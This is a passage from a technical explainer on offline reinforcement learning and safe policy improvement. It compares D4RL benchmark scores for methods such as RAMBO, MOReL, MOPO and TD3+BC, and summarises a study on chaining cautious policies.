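With $C=1.2$, one update can raise r's probability in the running example from 0.02 to at most 0.024. On a fixed dataset, repeated updates can still change the policy greatly, as explained earlier, and here r would have more than half of the probability after 18 updates. An online agent collects new data after each update and would discover that r usually fails. Deep SPI matched or exceeded strong online algorithms on a benchmark of 57 Atari games, but this result is not evidence about batch learning.

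### Results on common benchmarks

Researchers usually compare methods for large offline problems on D4RL, a public collection of datasets. A score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert. The table averages the scores on three simulated robots. "Medium" data come from a partly trained policy, "replay" data were collected while training that policy, and "medium-expert" data combine partly trained and expert behaviour.

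| Method | Random | Medium | Replay | Medium-expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAMBO | 24 | 86 | 84 | 82 |
| ARMOR | not tested | 82 | 78 | 103 |
| MOReL | 39 | 72 | 61 | 86 |
| MOPO | 15 | 39 | 59 | 25 |
| TD3+BC | 7 | 64 | 62 | 100 |
| Copying the data | 5 | 24 | 21 | 51 |

The ARMOR scores come from Bhardwaj and colleagues, and the others from Rigter and colleagues. TD3+BC is model-free. It maximises learned action values while staying close to the recorded actions, and in this respect it loosely resembles SPIBB.

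RAMBO's lead depends partly on tuning. Rigter and colleagues tried three settings per dataset and reported the one that scored best in the true environment. RAMBO then averaged 69 across all twelve datasets, compared with 64 for MOReL. Its average fell to 65 when they chose the setting from offline data alone, and to 58 without adversarial training. MOPO's scores also vary between publications. On medium data from the walking robot, it scores −0.2 in one table and 17.8 in the other.

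The adversary therefore helps, but the models have clear weaknesses. On medium-expert data from the hopping robot, copying the data scored 112, RAMBO 83 and MOPO 3. On six maze tasks, RAMBO averaged 11 and both MOPO and MOReL scored 0, while the model-free method IQL averaged 63. Rigter and colleagues suggest that model-based agents may be too aggressive and run into walls.

These scores provide little evidence about safe policy improvement. Each task has one fixed dataset, and the scores are averaged over four or five training runs on it, so the experiments don't measure the risk that another dataset from the same baseline would have led to a bad policy. They also report no CVaR.

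More recent results show how much a policy's distance from the data matters. In *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, Choi, Cho and Hong (2026) varied how far TD3+BC may move from the recorded actions on nine D4RL tasks. They compared TD3+BC with a chain of four policies, where the first stays close to the data and each later one stays close to the policy before it.

| Permitted movement | TD3+BC | Chain of four |
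|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.5 | 67 | 69 |
| Above 1.5, up to 10 | 42 | 80 |
| Above 10, up to 40 | 19 | 41 |

The chain's main advantage is that it tolerates a badly chosen setting, which helps when a learner cannot test several. Keeping later policies close to the first one instead of to their predecessors worked about equally well on average. The benefit therefore seems to come more from the cautious first policy, whose actions the algorithm uses to update its value estimates, than from changing the reference policy at each step. Choi and colleagues give no guarantee relative to the policy that collected the data, and even the chain often failed at the largest settings.
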